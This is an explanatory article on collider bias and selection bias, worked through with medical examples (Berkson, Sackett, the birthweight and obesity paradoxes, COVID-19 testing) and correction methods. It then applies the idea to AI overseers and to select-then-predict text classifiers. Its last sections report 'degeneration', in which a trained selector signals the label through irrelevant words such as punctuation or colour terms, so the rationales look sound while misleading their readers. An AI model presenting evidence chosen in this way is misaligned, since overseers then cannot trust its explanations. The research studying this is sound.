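# How a model's own selection of evidence can mislead the model and its overseers

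## How can choosing what to look at create a correlation that was not there?

A selection-induced correlation is a statistical association that exists among selected cases but is absent, or different, in the larger collection they came from. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, collider bias or selection bias. Much of the work on it comes from epidemiology, where researchers often have to rely on people who happened to enter a hospital or agreed to join a study.

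This effect matters for AI because many AI systems choose part of their material before they answer. A question-answering system may search a million documents and pass ten to a language model, which answers from those ten. Other systems pick out a few words of a text before classifying it, or make several attempts at a task and report one. Each of these is a selection step, a stage at which a system passes on part of its material and drops the rest. The selector is the part of the system that chooses the material, and the predictor is the part that answers from it. An overseer is a person or another model that judges the system from the evidence it shows, such as an auditor who checks whether an answer follows from its ten documents.

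Neither the predictor nor the overseer sees the dropped material. Even if every item that reaches them is genuine and accurately quoted, the collection can still mislead them, because selecting the items can create a pattern that was not in the full set of evidence.

### Independence and conditioning

Two properties, A and B, are independent when learning about one does not change the probability of the other. P(A) is the probability that A holds, and P(A | B) is the probability that A holds among cases where B does. In this notation, independence means P(A | B) = P(A), or equivalently P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Otherwise, the two properties are associated or, in the loose everyday sense, correlated.

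The vertical bar in P(A | B) stands for conditioning, which means keeping only the cases where B holds and counting again. *Causal inference*, a review of a primer by Pearl and colleagues, uses their plainer word for this, "filtering", and gives an example. Each participant has two independent numbers, X and Y, and Z is their sum. Knowing that a participant's X is 3 tells us nothing about their Y. But among participants whose Z is 10, anyone with an X of 3 must have a Y of 7. Filtering on Z creates a perfect negative correlation between X and Y without changing anyone's numbers.

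A selection step is a filter of this kind. Anyone who looks only at what a selector has passed on is conditioning on selection, usually without realising it. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) make the same point about medical cohorts in *Collider scope*, where analysing only the people who took part in a study means conditioning on participation.

### Relevant passages and confident passages

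Take a pool of 100 text passages that might help to answer a question. Half of them are relevant. Half of them sound confident, and tone has nothing to do with relevance. Independence fixes the size of each combination at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the pool:

| | Sounds confident | Does not sound confident |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 25 | 25 |
| Irrelevant | 25 | 25 |

A selector now shows every passage that has at least one of the two traits. It drops the 25 passages in the bottom right cell and shows the other 75. All 50 relevant passages are still there, and 25 of them sound confident. Only 25 irrelevant passages remain, and all of them sound confident. In symbols:

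P(confident | relevant, shown) = 25/50 = 1/2

P(confident | irrelevant, shown) = 25/25 = 1

In the full pool both figures were 1/2. Selection has moved the correlation between relevance and confident tone from 0 to −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tone also predicts relevance among the shown passages, since one that sounds hesitant is certain to be relevant, while one that sounds confident is relevant only half the time. An overseer reading the 75 passages could reasonably come to treat a confident tone as a sign that a passage is irrelevant, and a predictor trained on them could learn the same rule.

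The pattern correctly describes those 75 passages, and it will keep holding as long as the same selector chooses which passages from the pool the reader sees. It does not hold for passages that this selector has not filtered, where tone carries no information about relevance. It also fails as a causal claim, since rewriting a hesitant passage in a confident voice would not make it less relevant. According to *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024), associations of this type reflect no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data.

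A passage is shown only if it is relevant or sounds confident, so any shown passage that is not relevant must sound confident. Munafò and colleagues illustrate the same logic with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but a listener who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin landed heads. Researchers on probabilistic reasoning call this "explaining away", because finding one sufficient reason for the bell makes the other less probable. Similarly, two thirds of the shown passages sound confident, but learning that a passage is relevant lowers the probability that it sounds confident back to one half.

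Selection can also weaken or reverse an association that does exist. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey used the scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college admission test with a verbal and a mathematical part. The two scores had a correlation of 0.73. Downey then imagined colleges that admit everyone above some total score. With a minimum of 700 points, the correlation among those admitted was 0.69. It fell to about zero at a minimum of 1200 and to −0.41 at 1400. The correlation was most negative, at −0.84, in a college that rejects everyone below 1200 and loses everyone with 1300 or more to better-known colleges. A teacher who knew only that college's students might well conclude that verbal talent makes people worse at mathematics.

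### When the path between two variables is open

Causal graphs give a general way to predict where such correlations can arise. A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow, and following the arrows never leads back to the same point. Suppose A and B have no direct link and a third variable, C, lies between them. There are three ways to arrange the arrows.

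- In a chain, A → C → B, the influence of A reaches B through C. Rain makes roads wet, and wet roads lengthen braking distances. Rain and braking distance are associated, but among wet roads alone, knowing whether it rained adds nothing.
- With a common cause, A ← C → B, one variable influences two others. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, use the example of smoking, which leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer. Carrying matches therefore goes along with lung cancer without causing it. The association disappears when one looks at smokers and non-smokers separately.
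- With a collider, A → C ← B, two variables influence a third. Here conditioning has the opposite effect: A and B are independent to begin with, and become associated when one looks only at cases with a given value of C.

The d-separation rule combines these cases for graphs of any size. The d stands for "directional". *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains the rule in terms of paths. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain, or on a common cause, closes the path that runs through it. A collider closes its path by default, but conditioning on the collider, or on anything it influences, stops it from doing so. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed.

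Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, showed that the rule is sound, meaning that variables it separates are independent. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, turned it into an algorithm that finds every independence a graph implies, in time proportional to the number of arrows. (Both are online reissues of conference papers from the late 1980s.) The rule does not guarantee that variables joined by an open path are associated, because the particular probabilities can cancel the association out.

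In the passages example, the graph is relevant → shown ← confident. The path between relevance and confidence is closed for anyone who can examine the whole pool, but open for an overseer who sees only the shown passages. Conditioning on something the collider influences also opens the path. Suppose an analyst never looks at the selector's choices and studies only a log of passages that users clicked. Users can click only on passages the system showed them, so a click is an effect of being shown, and the log contains the same false correlation.

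### Berkson's argument and the structural definition

The statistician Joseph Berkson gave the effect its classic form in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He examined a belief of the time that gall bladder disease and diabetes were connected. Some doctors were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes. Berkson argued that hospital records could show a correlation between the two diseases even if the population had none, because either disease can put a person in hospital.

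Downey works through a simplified version. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, with no connection between the two. People with one of the diseases have a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample, people with both have a nearly 10% chance, and people with neither have a 1% chance. In the sample, about 6% of the diabetics have gall bladder disease, against 13% of the other patients. Both figures are above the true 3% because sick people are more likely to be admitted, but the gap between them comes entirely from how admission selects patients. The false correlation appears even though the hospital, unlike the passage selector, follows no strict rule and admits some people with neither disease while missing most of those with both.

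By 2004 epidemiologists were using the term "selection bias" for many problems, from volunteers who differ from the general public to patients who drop out of trials. Hernán and colleagues argued that these problems share one causal structure. They defined selection bias as the bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure (the suspected cause) or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome (what the exposure might affect) or a cause of the outcome.

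Because the definition includes the words "or a cause of", a selector can make relevance and tone correlate without measuring either. For example, it might favour passages from well-known websites and passages that share many words with the question. Well-known sites may have a confident house style, and a passage on the right topic is likely both to be relevant and to share words with the question. The path then runs from relevance back to topic, forward to selection, back to the website and forward to tone. Selection is the only collider on this path, and looking only at shown passages opens it. An engineer could not detect this by searching the selector's code for mentions of tone, because there would be none.

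### How it differs from confounding and from noise

Hernán and colleagues identify three structural sources of association between two variables: one causes the other, the two share a common cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect. Epidemiologists call the bias from a common cause confounding, and the bias from conditioning on a common effect selection bias. The two biases can look identical in a table of results, but they need different remedies.

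Suppose experts write more relevant and more confident passages than laypeople do. Relevance and tone then correlate across the whole pool, before any selection. Seeing every passage would not remove this correlation, but comparing experts with experts and laypeople with laypeople would. In the original example, neither the full pool nor a random sample of it contains a correlation. Splitting the passages into shown and dropped creates one. Adjusting for every measurable variable is therefore a poor general policy, since one of those variables may be a collider. A recent primer, *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, similarly warns that controlling for confounding does not by itself make a causal conclusion valid, because the way people enter a study can separately distort the result.

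The distinction does not always change what an analyst should do. Hernán and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of exercise and heart disease among firefighters, in which family background influences both the subjects' choice of career and their health. The investigators would have to compare people of similar backgrounds whatever they called the problem. Knowing its structure would still help them plan which information to collect.

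Selection differs from sampling noise, which can also make two unrelated properties look correlated in a small sample but shrinks as the sample grows. Among n relevant passages drawn at random, the share that sounds confident typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√n, which is seven percentage points for 50 passages and less than a hundredth of a point for 50 million. All the irrelevant passages shown sound confident, so the gap between the two groups approaches 50 points, not zero, as the selector processes more passages.

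More data can make matters worse by making a wrong figure look precise. Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of nine million people in which a genetic score had no association with a health outcome. The score was linked to a personal trait, and both the trait and the outcome made people less likely to join the study. About 500,000 people ended up in the sample. In one setting, each standard deviation of the trait or the outcome multiplied the odds of being missing by 1.8, and the score accounted for 4% of the variation in the trait. In 100 runs of this setting, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero. The error was tiny, averaging −0.006 standard deviations of the outcome for each standard deviation of the score, and a small study would not have distinguished it from chance. When selection was weaker, with a multiplier of 1.2, 91 of the 100 intervals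 contained zero.

An overseer who doubts ten selected passages therefore gains little protection against this error by asking for a thousand more from the same selector.

### When selection does no harm

Nobody can read a million documents, so some selection is unavoidable, and much of it is harmless. Selection misleads when the rule for choosing documents depends on the things the reader wants to compare and the reader doesn't account for the rule.

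A selector that passes on 90% of the relevant passages and 10% of the irrelevant ones, regardless of tone, creates no correlation between relevance and confident tone. The shown passages are mostly relevant, but half of each group still sounds confident. Kraus used this point in an early defence of hospital research, *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic…* (December 1954), which argued that Berkson's warning applied mainly to comparisons of one active disease with another. Kraus reasoned that smoking does not by itself bring anyone to a hospital, so hospital data could not produce a false link of Berkson's type between smoking and lung cancer.

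A rule can depend on both traits without making them correlate. Suppose each trait doubles a passage's chance of being shown, from 20% with neither trait to 40% with one and 80% with both. From the four groups of 25 passages, the selector then shows 20 that are relevant and confident, 10 that are only relevant, 10 that are only confident and 5 that are neither. Two thirds of the relevant passages sound confident (20 of 30), and so do two thirds of the irrelevant ones (10 of 15). The selector has raised the overall share of confident passages, but a confident passage is still no more likely to be relevant than any other.

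Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give the general condition. Let S = 1 mean that a case is selected, let X and Y be the two traits, and write the chance of selection as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY.

The number δ₃ measures interaction, or how far the effect of having both traits departs from the product of their separate effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the bias appears in the odds ratio, which compares the odds of one trait with and without the other and equals 1 when the two are independent. Selection multiplies this ratio by e^δ₃. Under the doubling rule, δ₃ is zero and the odds ratio does not change. Under the "at least one" rule, a second trait adds nothing to the first, which is an extreme negative interaction. A selector that strongly favours passages with both traits has a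 positive interaction and makes relevance and confidence seem to go together, so the direction of the error depends on the rule. Hernán and colleagues draw the same contrast between "or" and "and" mechanisms, and point out that a causal graph alone cannot distinguish them.

The doubling rule is a special case that a selector would follow exactly only by luck or by design. Even then, it prevents a correlation only among the shown passages. Among the 55 that the selector drops, 25% of the relevant passages sound confident, compared with 43% of the irrelevant ones. Hernán and colleagues' appendix gives the general result that conditioning on a common effect of two independent causes always makes them correlate in at least one of the two groups, the selected or the rejected.

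Knowing the selection rule can also help. An overseer who knows that the selector shows every passage with at least one trait knows that no relevant passage is missing, and so can trust the finding that half of the relevant passages sound confident. The matching figure for irrelevant passages, 100%, is meaningless, because the selector never shows an irrelevant passage that doesn't sound confident. The overseer cannot work out the right figure from the 75 passages shown. If the selector had also shown one in five of the passages with neither trait, the overseer would have seen five of them and could have counted each one five times to recover the original 25. Hernán and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting, but it works only if every type of case has some chance of selection and the analyst can estimate that chance. Such an estimate may be possible for a hospital's admission policy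 or a fixed search filter. It is harder to make for a selector inside a neural network, whose rule was learned from data and never written down.

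## What do the medical cases show about the size of the error and its correction?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how large a correlation caused by selection can be, because researchers can sometimes compare a selected group with the population it came from. The selected groups in the four cases below are hospital patients, underweight babies, people tested for COVID-19 by health services, and people with a chronic disease. The errors range from negligible to large enough to reverse a conclusion.

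### Hospital patients

Berkson's 1946 argument was arithmetic, and nobody demonstrated the effect in real patients for about three decades, until Sackett (1979) reported data in *Bias in Analytic Research*. Interviewers had asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and recent hospital stays. Of 2,784 people, 257 had been in hospital during the previous six months. The causal graph is respiratory disease → hospital ← disease of the bones and organs of movement ("bone disease" below).

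| Respiratory disease | Bone disease | In the population | In hospital | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17 | 5 | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | 207 | 15 | 7.2% |
| No | Yes | 184 | 18 | 9.8% |
| No | No | 2,376 | 219 | 9.2% |

In the whole sample the odds ratio between the two diseases was 1.06, which is close to no association. Among the 257 hospital patients it was 4.06. The last column accounts for the difference. Write p₁₁ for the chance of a hospital stay with both diseases, p₀₀ with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ with only one. Then

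odds ratio in hospital = odds ratio in population × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁).

The fraction on the right equals 3.82, and 1.06 × 3.82 is 4.06. This is the rule from Gkatzionis and colleagues again, with the fraction in place of e^δ₃.

An online textbook chapter, *Collider bias*, gives the usual explanation, that each disease independently puts people in hospital. The counts fit this only loosely. People with respiratory disease alone had been in hospital slightly less often than people with neither disease, and nearly all of the distortion comes from the 17 people who had both, five of whom had been in hospital. Because that group of five is so small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the figure of 4.06 runs from 1.3 to 12.

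In Sackett's second example, hospital admission lowered the odds ratio instead of raising it. The odds ratio between fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease was 1.89 in the population but 0.37 in hospital, because only one of the 13 people with both conditions had been admitted. Two more such patients would have raised the hospital figure to about 1.1. The examples show that admission can strengthen or weaken an association, but they give a poor estimate of how much.

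### Underweight babies

Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die than other babies. Yet the epidemiologist Yerushalmy found that among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* describes this finding and adds that above about 3,000 grams, smokers' babies were more likely to die. Among babies of low birth weight born in the United States in 1991, the death rate for smokers' babies was 0.79 times the rate for non-smokers' babies.

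The collider explanation uses the graph smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death, with a further arrow from smoking to death. The outcome, death, shares a cause with selection but does not influence it. In an invented example, half of non-smokers' underweight babies are small because of a serious defect, and 20% of babies with the defect die, against 2% of the others. The overall death rate in this group is 11%. Smoking makes many otherwise healthy babies small, so perhaps only a quarter of smokers' underweight babies have the defect. Even if smoking raises both death rates by a quarter, to 25% and 2.5%, the overall rate among smokers' underweight babies is only 8.1%, so smoking looks protective although it increases the risk of death for babies with and without the defect.

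Whether real defects are common and deadly enough to produce the reversal is a separate question. The simulations in *Quantification of collider-stratification bias and the birthweight paradox* produced a reversal when birth weight and death shared substantial causes that the analysis had left out. The same crossing of death rates appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, older with younger mothers, and women with high blood pressure with women without it. Some researchers instead attribute the crossing to the denominator, and divide deaths by the number of all fetuses still in the womb at a given stage of pregnancy rather than only the babies born at that stage.

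### People tested for COVID-19

Early research on COVID-19 depended on people who had taken a test, entered a hospital or signed up to an app. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* with the graph health worker → tested ← severe symptoms. In a simplified version of British policy up to late April 2020, tests go only to front-line health workers and members of the public ill enough to need hospital care. The tested group contains health workers however ill they are, but only severe cases from the rest of the public. Health workers therefore appear to get milder disease, even if heavy exposure to the virus makes their disease worse.

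The team then examined real testing in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. Only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had test data at the time. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medication, air pollution and ancestry. Any of these 811 could therefore have a false or distorted association with COVID-19 among the tested participants. The team found strong selection but could not measure how large the errors were, because nobody knew which untested participants had been infected.

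In a study of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, the results varied widely with the sample. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people on these drugs were twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms. An earlier, smaller batch of the same data had given an odds ratio above four. Among app users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation, and the researchers who ran the app study had also found that non-random participation could account for their result.

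Griffith and colleagues also tried to explain a report that smoking protected against COVID-19. They assumed that smoking had no effect, set the share of smokers at 27% in the population and 5% in the sample, and varied how strongly infection influenced selection. In 40% of the settings they tried, selection alone produced at least a twofold association in either direction. The 40% is a share of those settings, not the probability that the original report was wrong.

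### Obesity among people who are already ill

The "obesity paradox" is the finding that obese people with certain diseases live longer than thinner people with the same disease. *Collider bias* summarises a 2014 analysis by Banack and Kaufman of a large American health survey. Obese people's risk of death was 1.24 times that of others in the whole group, but 0.79 times that of others among people with cardiovascular disease. The graph has the same shape as in the birth-weight case: obesity → heart disease ← unmeasured cause → death, with a direct arrow from obesity to death. A heart patient who is not obese probably became ill for some other reason, and that reason may be deadlier than obesity.

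Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, asked how strong those arrows would have to be. They used diabetes as the disease and modeled the log odds of diabetes and of death with two logistic equations. Half of their model population was obese, and half had the unmeasured cause. They varied the coefficients from −3 to 3. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 by about 20.

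When obesity had no effect on death, restricting the analysis to diabetics made it look slightly protective. When obesity multiplied the odds of death by 2.7, the association reversed only in extreme settings, such as one where obesity and an unmeasured cause each multiplied the odds of diabetes by 20 and the unmeasured cause also multiplied the odds of death by 20. Sperrin and colleagues concluded that a reversal requires either a very powerful unmeasured cause, which researchers would probably have noticed, or a true effect too small to matter much. They also cited a review that found a similar protective association in the general population, where people had not been selected by disease.

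The argument is weaker for small effects. The effect of 1.24 in the American survey is far below 2.7, and a weak effect is much easier to reverse. A 24% higher risk of death still matters when the condition is as common as obesity. The survey's whole-population figure also suggests harm, which fits poorly with the review that Sperrin and colleagues cite.

Data from another American study, in *From bad to worse*, suggest that smoking is part of the answer. In the whole study population, obese people died at 1.10 times the rate of others before adjustment for smoking and 1.07 times after it, so the adjustment made little difference. Among people with cardiovascular disease, the ratio was 0.89 for smokers and 1.20 for non-smokers. This fits the collider explanation, which predicts that smoking will distort the comparison more among patients than in the whole population. But obesity still looked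 protective among the smokers, who all share this cause of heart disease, so something else must contribute, perhaps differences in how much they smoked. Sperrin and colleagues list other candidates, including earlier diagnosis in obese people and weight loss caused by severe illness.

Prostate cancer shows the opposite pattern. Obese men are less likely than other men to be diagnosed with localised prostate cancer, but more likely to die of it once diagnosed. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, ran simulations based on Swedish data on about 370,000 men. Under plausible assumptions, the collider error was generally below 4%, even when an unmeasured cause multiplied the odds of both diagnosis and death by 10 for each standard deviation. The error was small mainly because body weight has little influence on who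 is diagnosed. An increase of one standard deviation in body mass index multiplied the odds of diagnosis by 0.92.

### What makes the error large or small

The size of the bias depends a good deal on how the exposure and the outcome are connected to the collider. According to Banack and colleagues, Greenland showed in 2003 that the bias can be about as large as ordinary confounding when both influence the collider directly, as in Sackett's data. It tends to be smaller when one of them is connected to the collider only through a common cause, as in the birth-weight and obesity cases. It is usually smallest when both connections are indirect, an arrangement called M-bias after the shape of its graph. Banack and colleagues cite an estimate that M-bias is typically under 5%, but 10% to 25% when the variables are very common or interact.

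*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016) notes that Greenland's comparison assumes the causes of the collider do not interact on the odds-ratio scale. Under that assumption, one weak arrow on the path is enough to keep the error small, but this no longer holds if the causes interact. In one of the prostate simulations, Stocks and colleagues kept the weak effect of body weight on diagnosis but made the unmeasured cause change that effect strongly. The true odds ratio for death was 1.12, and the selected cases gave 0.89. They regard interactions of that strength as hypothetical for prostate cancer. A rare unmeasured cause produces little error however strong it is, because it affects few of the selected cases.

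Gkatzionis and colleagues measured the error directly in a British study that recruited women during pregnancy and followed their children. A mother's education should not predict her child's sex, and in the full sample it did not. But by age 20, only 22% of the sons and 36% of the daughters returned a questionnaire, and the children of educated mothers were more likely to take part. Among those who replied, the odds of being one sex rather than the other changed by a factor of 1.12 with each step up in the mother's education. The p-value was about 0.00002, so a researcher without access to the full sample would have had strong statistical grounds for believing the association was real.

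The researchers also estimated the interaction between education and sex in participation at 0.133 on the log scale, close to the observed error of 0.134. All six of the mothers' traits they studied were associated with returning the questionnaire, but only the results for education and smoking, the two traits with clear interactions, were clearly distorted. Strong selection on a trait is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

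### Weighting the selected cases

The standard correction, inverse-probability weighting, generalises the earlier step of counting a passage five times when the selector shows one in five of its kind. Each selected case i receives the weight

wᵢ = 1 / P(S = 1 | traits of case i),

where S = 1 again means that the case is selected. To estimate the population average of some quantity y, the analyst divides the sum of wᵢyᵢ over the selected cases by the sum of their weights.

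In Sackett's data, each of the five hospital patients with both diseases gets a weight of 17/5 = 3.4. The weights for the other rows of the table are 13.8, 10.2 and 10.8. Multiplying the hospital counts by these weights returns 17, 207, 184 and 2,376 people, and the odds ratio falls from 4.06 back to 1.06.

The correction is perfect only because the weights came from the full population table, which already contained the answer. Sackett quotes Berkson's 1946 remark that correcting the hospital figures seemed to require data that would already answer the original question.

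A correction based on less detailed information can remove none of the error. Suppose an analyst knows the admission rate for people with and without each disease, but not for combinations of the two, and multiplies the separate rates together to estimate each patient's chance of admission. Every weight is then one factor for respiratory disease times another for bone disease. These factors cancel in the odds ratio, which stays at 4.06. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that many applied studies make a similar mistake by estimating the weights from a logistic model without interactions.

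### When the original distribution is recoverable

Hospital records alone cannot show whether Sackett's two diseases are associated. The same 257 patients could have come from a population with an odds ratio of 1.06 and unequal admission rates, or from one with an odds ratio of 4.06 and equal rates. More hospital data would not distinguish the two. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) addresses the general problem by treating selection as one more variable in the causal graph.

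The d-separation rule identifies two favourable situations. In the simpler one, selection is independent of the outcome Y given the exposure X. Then P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X), so the selected cases give the right answer without correction. A study that recruits too many smokers can still measure how often smokers fall ill, if neither illness nor its other causes affect recruitment.

In the other situation, selection and outcome are associated, but only through some further variables C that the study has recorded. The selected cases then give the right answer within each level of C, and outside data supply the proportions in which to combine those answers:

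P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x).

An example without an exposure is a postal survey about an infection in a town where half the adults are over 60. Of the older adults, 80% reply and 10% have had the infection. Of the younger ones, 20% reply and 30% have had it. Among those who reply, the infection rate is 14%. A census shows that the two age groups are equal in size, so the analyst averages their rates and gets the correct figure, 20%, without learning whether any non-respondent was infected. The method fails if, among people of the same age, those who have had the infection are more likely to reply.

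Griffith and colleagues distinguish samples that sit inside a larger, representative dataset from samples that stand alone. With the first kind, analysts can compare selected with unselected people and estimate the weights. UK Biobank is close to this kind, although its volunteers are not typical of the population and it lacked data on symptoms and on people's readiness to seek care, both of which influence who gets tested. A set of hospital records with no information on people outside the hospital is the second kind. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* addresses this problem for a group of hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Only about 15% of cases, the most severe, need hospital care, so such a group provides very little direct evidence about the other 85%.

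### Bounding the error

When the weights are unknown, an analyst can still ask how large the error could be. Banack and colleagues explain a bound that Smith and VanderWeele published in 2019 for graphs like the one for obesity. Among exposed people, let y₁ be the factor by which the unmeasured cause multiplies the risk of the outcome, and s₁ the factor by which it multiplies the chance of selection. Let y₀ and s₀ be the same factors among unexposed people. Selection can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

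B = [y₁s₁ / (y₁ + s₁ − 1)] × [y₀s₀ / (y₀ + s₀ − 1)].

B is 1.8 if all four factors are 2, and 5.2 if all four are 4. If the unmeasured cause has no link to selection, or none to the outcome, B is 1 and there is no error. Swapping the exposed and unexposed groups gives the limit for an error in the other direction.

Moving the risk ratio for obesity from 1.24 to 0.79 takes an error of 1.57. For the bound B to reach that size with four equal factors, each would have to be at least 1.8. An unmeasured cause of that strength is easy to imagine, so the bound does not rule out collider bias as the whole explanation of the survey result. But B is the largest possible error, and the simulations by Sperrin and Stocks and their colleagues suggest that errors are usually much smaller.

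Another approach, which Griffith and colleagues credit to Aronow and Lee, assumes only that every selection probability lies between two chosen values. For Sackett's hospital patients, a range of 5% to 30% allows a population odds ratio anywhere from 0.1 to 146, which is too wide to be useful. A range of 8% to 12% narrows the odds ratio to between 1.8 and 9.1. This narrower interval misses the true value of 1.06, and would wrongly look like solid evidence of an association, because the real admission rate for people with both diseases was 29%, outside the assumed range.

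*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) presents a method for estimating the worst average error that a model trained on selected patients could make in the whole target population. It addresses tools such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three American healthcare systems and later performed poorly elsewhere. The method assumes that developers know some of the variables behind selection, such as income and education, and can observe them in the population. It reweights the model's errors on the selected patients by these variables, as in inverse-probability weighting, and then uses a second factor to account for the worst case over the remaining selection variables, such as disability.

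The method searches for those remaining variables by looking for ones that help reconcile the selected patients with published population averages. Liu and colleagues report that the bound stayed close to the true error in synthetic data and in two sets of medical records. Their search for selection variables excludes the outcome, so it does not cover a hospital that admits people because they have the disease the model predicts.

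### What the methods need to know about the selection rule

| Method | Knowledge of the selection rule | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | The chance of selection for every relevant combination of traits, with none at zero | Usually records on some unselected cases |
| Combining groups with outside data | Which variables link selection to the outcome | The distribution of those variables in the population |
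| Smith and VanderWeele's bound | Upper limits on how strongly an unmeasured cause affects selection and outcome | None |
| Liu and colleagues' bound | Some of the selection variables, with the rest among those on record | Population averages and variances |

Selected cases alone cannot confirm that this knowledge is correct. Griffith and colleagues point out that the selected cases cannot show whether some type of case had no chance of selection, or whether the model behind the weights is right. Comparing the sample with known population averages is a sensible check, but it can miss an interaction. In Sackett's data, 8.0% of the population and 7.8% of the hospital patients had respiratory disease, while 7.2% and 8.9% had bone disease. The hospital patients look like a fair sample on these averages, but the odds ratio between the two diseases is nearly four times as high among them as in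 the population.

For this reason Griffith and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem through the way a study is designed to sample people. Sackett could measure the error because the interviewers had chosen households at random and so also reached the 2,527 people who had not recently been in hospital.

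## Can a model's feature selector make an irrelevant word predict the label?

Inside a neural network, the selector and the predictor usually learn together. Training keeps adjusting what the selector shows according to how well the predictor performs with it, whereas a hospital does not change its admission policy because of what a researcher concludes from its records. Researchers have studied the consequences of this joint training most closely in select-then-predict models, which are text classifiers designed to show the evidence they use. The selector, which many papers call the generator, picks a few words from a text, and the predictor assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative", from those words alone. The selected words are called the rationale.

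### How the two parts learn together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola developed the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), using reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where users describe beers and rate their appearance, smell, palate and taste. When the model predicts a high rating for appearance, it should show a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out remarks about taste.

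A review is a sequence of l words, x = (x₁, …, x_l). For each word the selector computes a probability of showing it, and then draws a mask z = (z₁, …, z_l), in which z_t is 1 if the predictor sees word t and 0 if it does not. Let f(z, x) be the rating that the predictor gives after reading only the shown words, and y the reviewer's real rating. The cost of a mask is

cost = (f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

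The squared term measures the prediction error. The λ₁ term, the sparsity penalty, increases with each word shown. The λ₂ term increases with each switch between hidden and shown words, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words.

Nobody tells the model which words are right. Training draws a few masks for each review, makes the ones with low loss more likely, and at the same time adjusts the predictor to do better with the words it receives. Later versions that predict a class instead of a rating replace the squared error with −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct label.

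Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews concerned which aspect of the beer. In the first results, 96% of the words the selector chose for appearance came from sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a neural network with an attention mechanism and 38% for a simpler classifier.

Words hidden from the predictor can still affect its answer, because the selector reads the entire review. A damning sentence that the predictor never sees can change the answer by changing which other words the selector shows. The design seemed to guarantee that hidden words had no effect, which most explanations of neural networks cannot do, because the predictor receives only the selected words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* repeated this claim in 2025, stating that the arrangement ensures that the selected words were responsible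 for the classification.

### Degeneration

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a failure they called degeneration, in which the selector makes an irrelevant word predict the label. Suppose the selector shows only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then answer correctly by detecting whether it has received a first or last word. The rationale is as short as possible and sufficient for the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative.

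They also produced it in trained models. In one version, they gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With this hint, the selector could mark positive reviews by showing a full stop and negative ones by showing a comma. When the models showed 10% of each review, the hint raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, but the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86% to 68%. In a set of shorter reviews, the hinted selector left out most of the useful evidence. A new predictor trained only on the omitted words reached 86% accuracy, almost the same as the model's own 87%.

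Degeneration can be harder to spot when the selector shows a plausible word instead of a lone full stop, which an overseer would dismiss at once. In a model without the hint, Yu and colleagues found that the selector often showed colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" for a positive review and "yellow" for a negative one. Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so a selector can use some colours for one label and the rest for the other. This model reached 76% accuracy, against 82% for a classifier that read the whole review. "Yellow" is a believable reason for a poor rating, and it may even be a real one, since the experiment did not rule out that reviewers preferred dark beers.

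Other groups have since encountered the same problem. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports degeneration in most cases with its own network, which eventually selected the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists degeneration among the problems that remain when the selector and predictor are pre-trained language models.

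### How a fixed selector breaks independence

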